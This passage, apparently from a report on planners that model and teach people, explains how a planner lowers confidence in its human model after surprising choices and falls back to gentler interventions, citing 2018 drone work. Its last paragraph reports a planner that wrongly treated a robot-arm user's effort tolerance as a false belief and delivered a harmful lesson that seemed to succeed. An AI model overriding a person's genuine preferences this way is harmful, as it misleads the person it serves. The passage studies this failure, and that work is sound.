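A planner can also start with its best model and switch to a weaker intervention if the person doesn't behave as predicted. Suppose it gives its fitted model a 90 per cent chance of being right, and gives the other 10 per cent to a model in which the person picks either button at random. If the person then makes three choices in a row that each had only a 10 per cent chance under the fitted model, the chance that the fitted model is right falls to 7 per cent. In the lag example, the planner would then stop exaggerating and show natural trials, which can't make the person overshoot.

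In 2018, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues used a related method to keep a drone away from a walking person. When the person's movements didn't match its model, the drone made less definite predictions and left more room around the person. The robot that played tag with people could also act more cautiously when it was unsure of its predictions. Neither experiment tested whether this kind of caution protects people from being taught something false.

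The planner detects a failure only after the person responds, and by then a single strong lesson may have done harm. Some failures also produce no surprise. In one case, the planner wrongly treated a robot arm user's tolerance for effort as a false belief, and its harmful lesson appeared to succeed.
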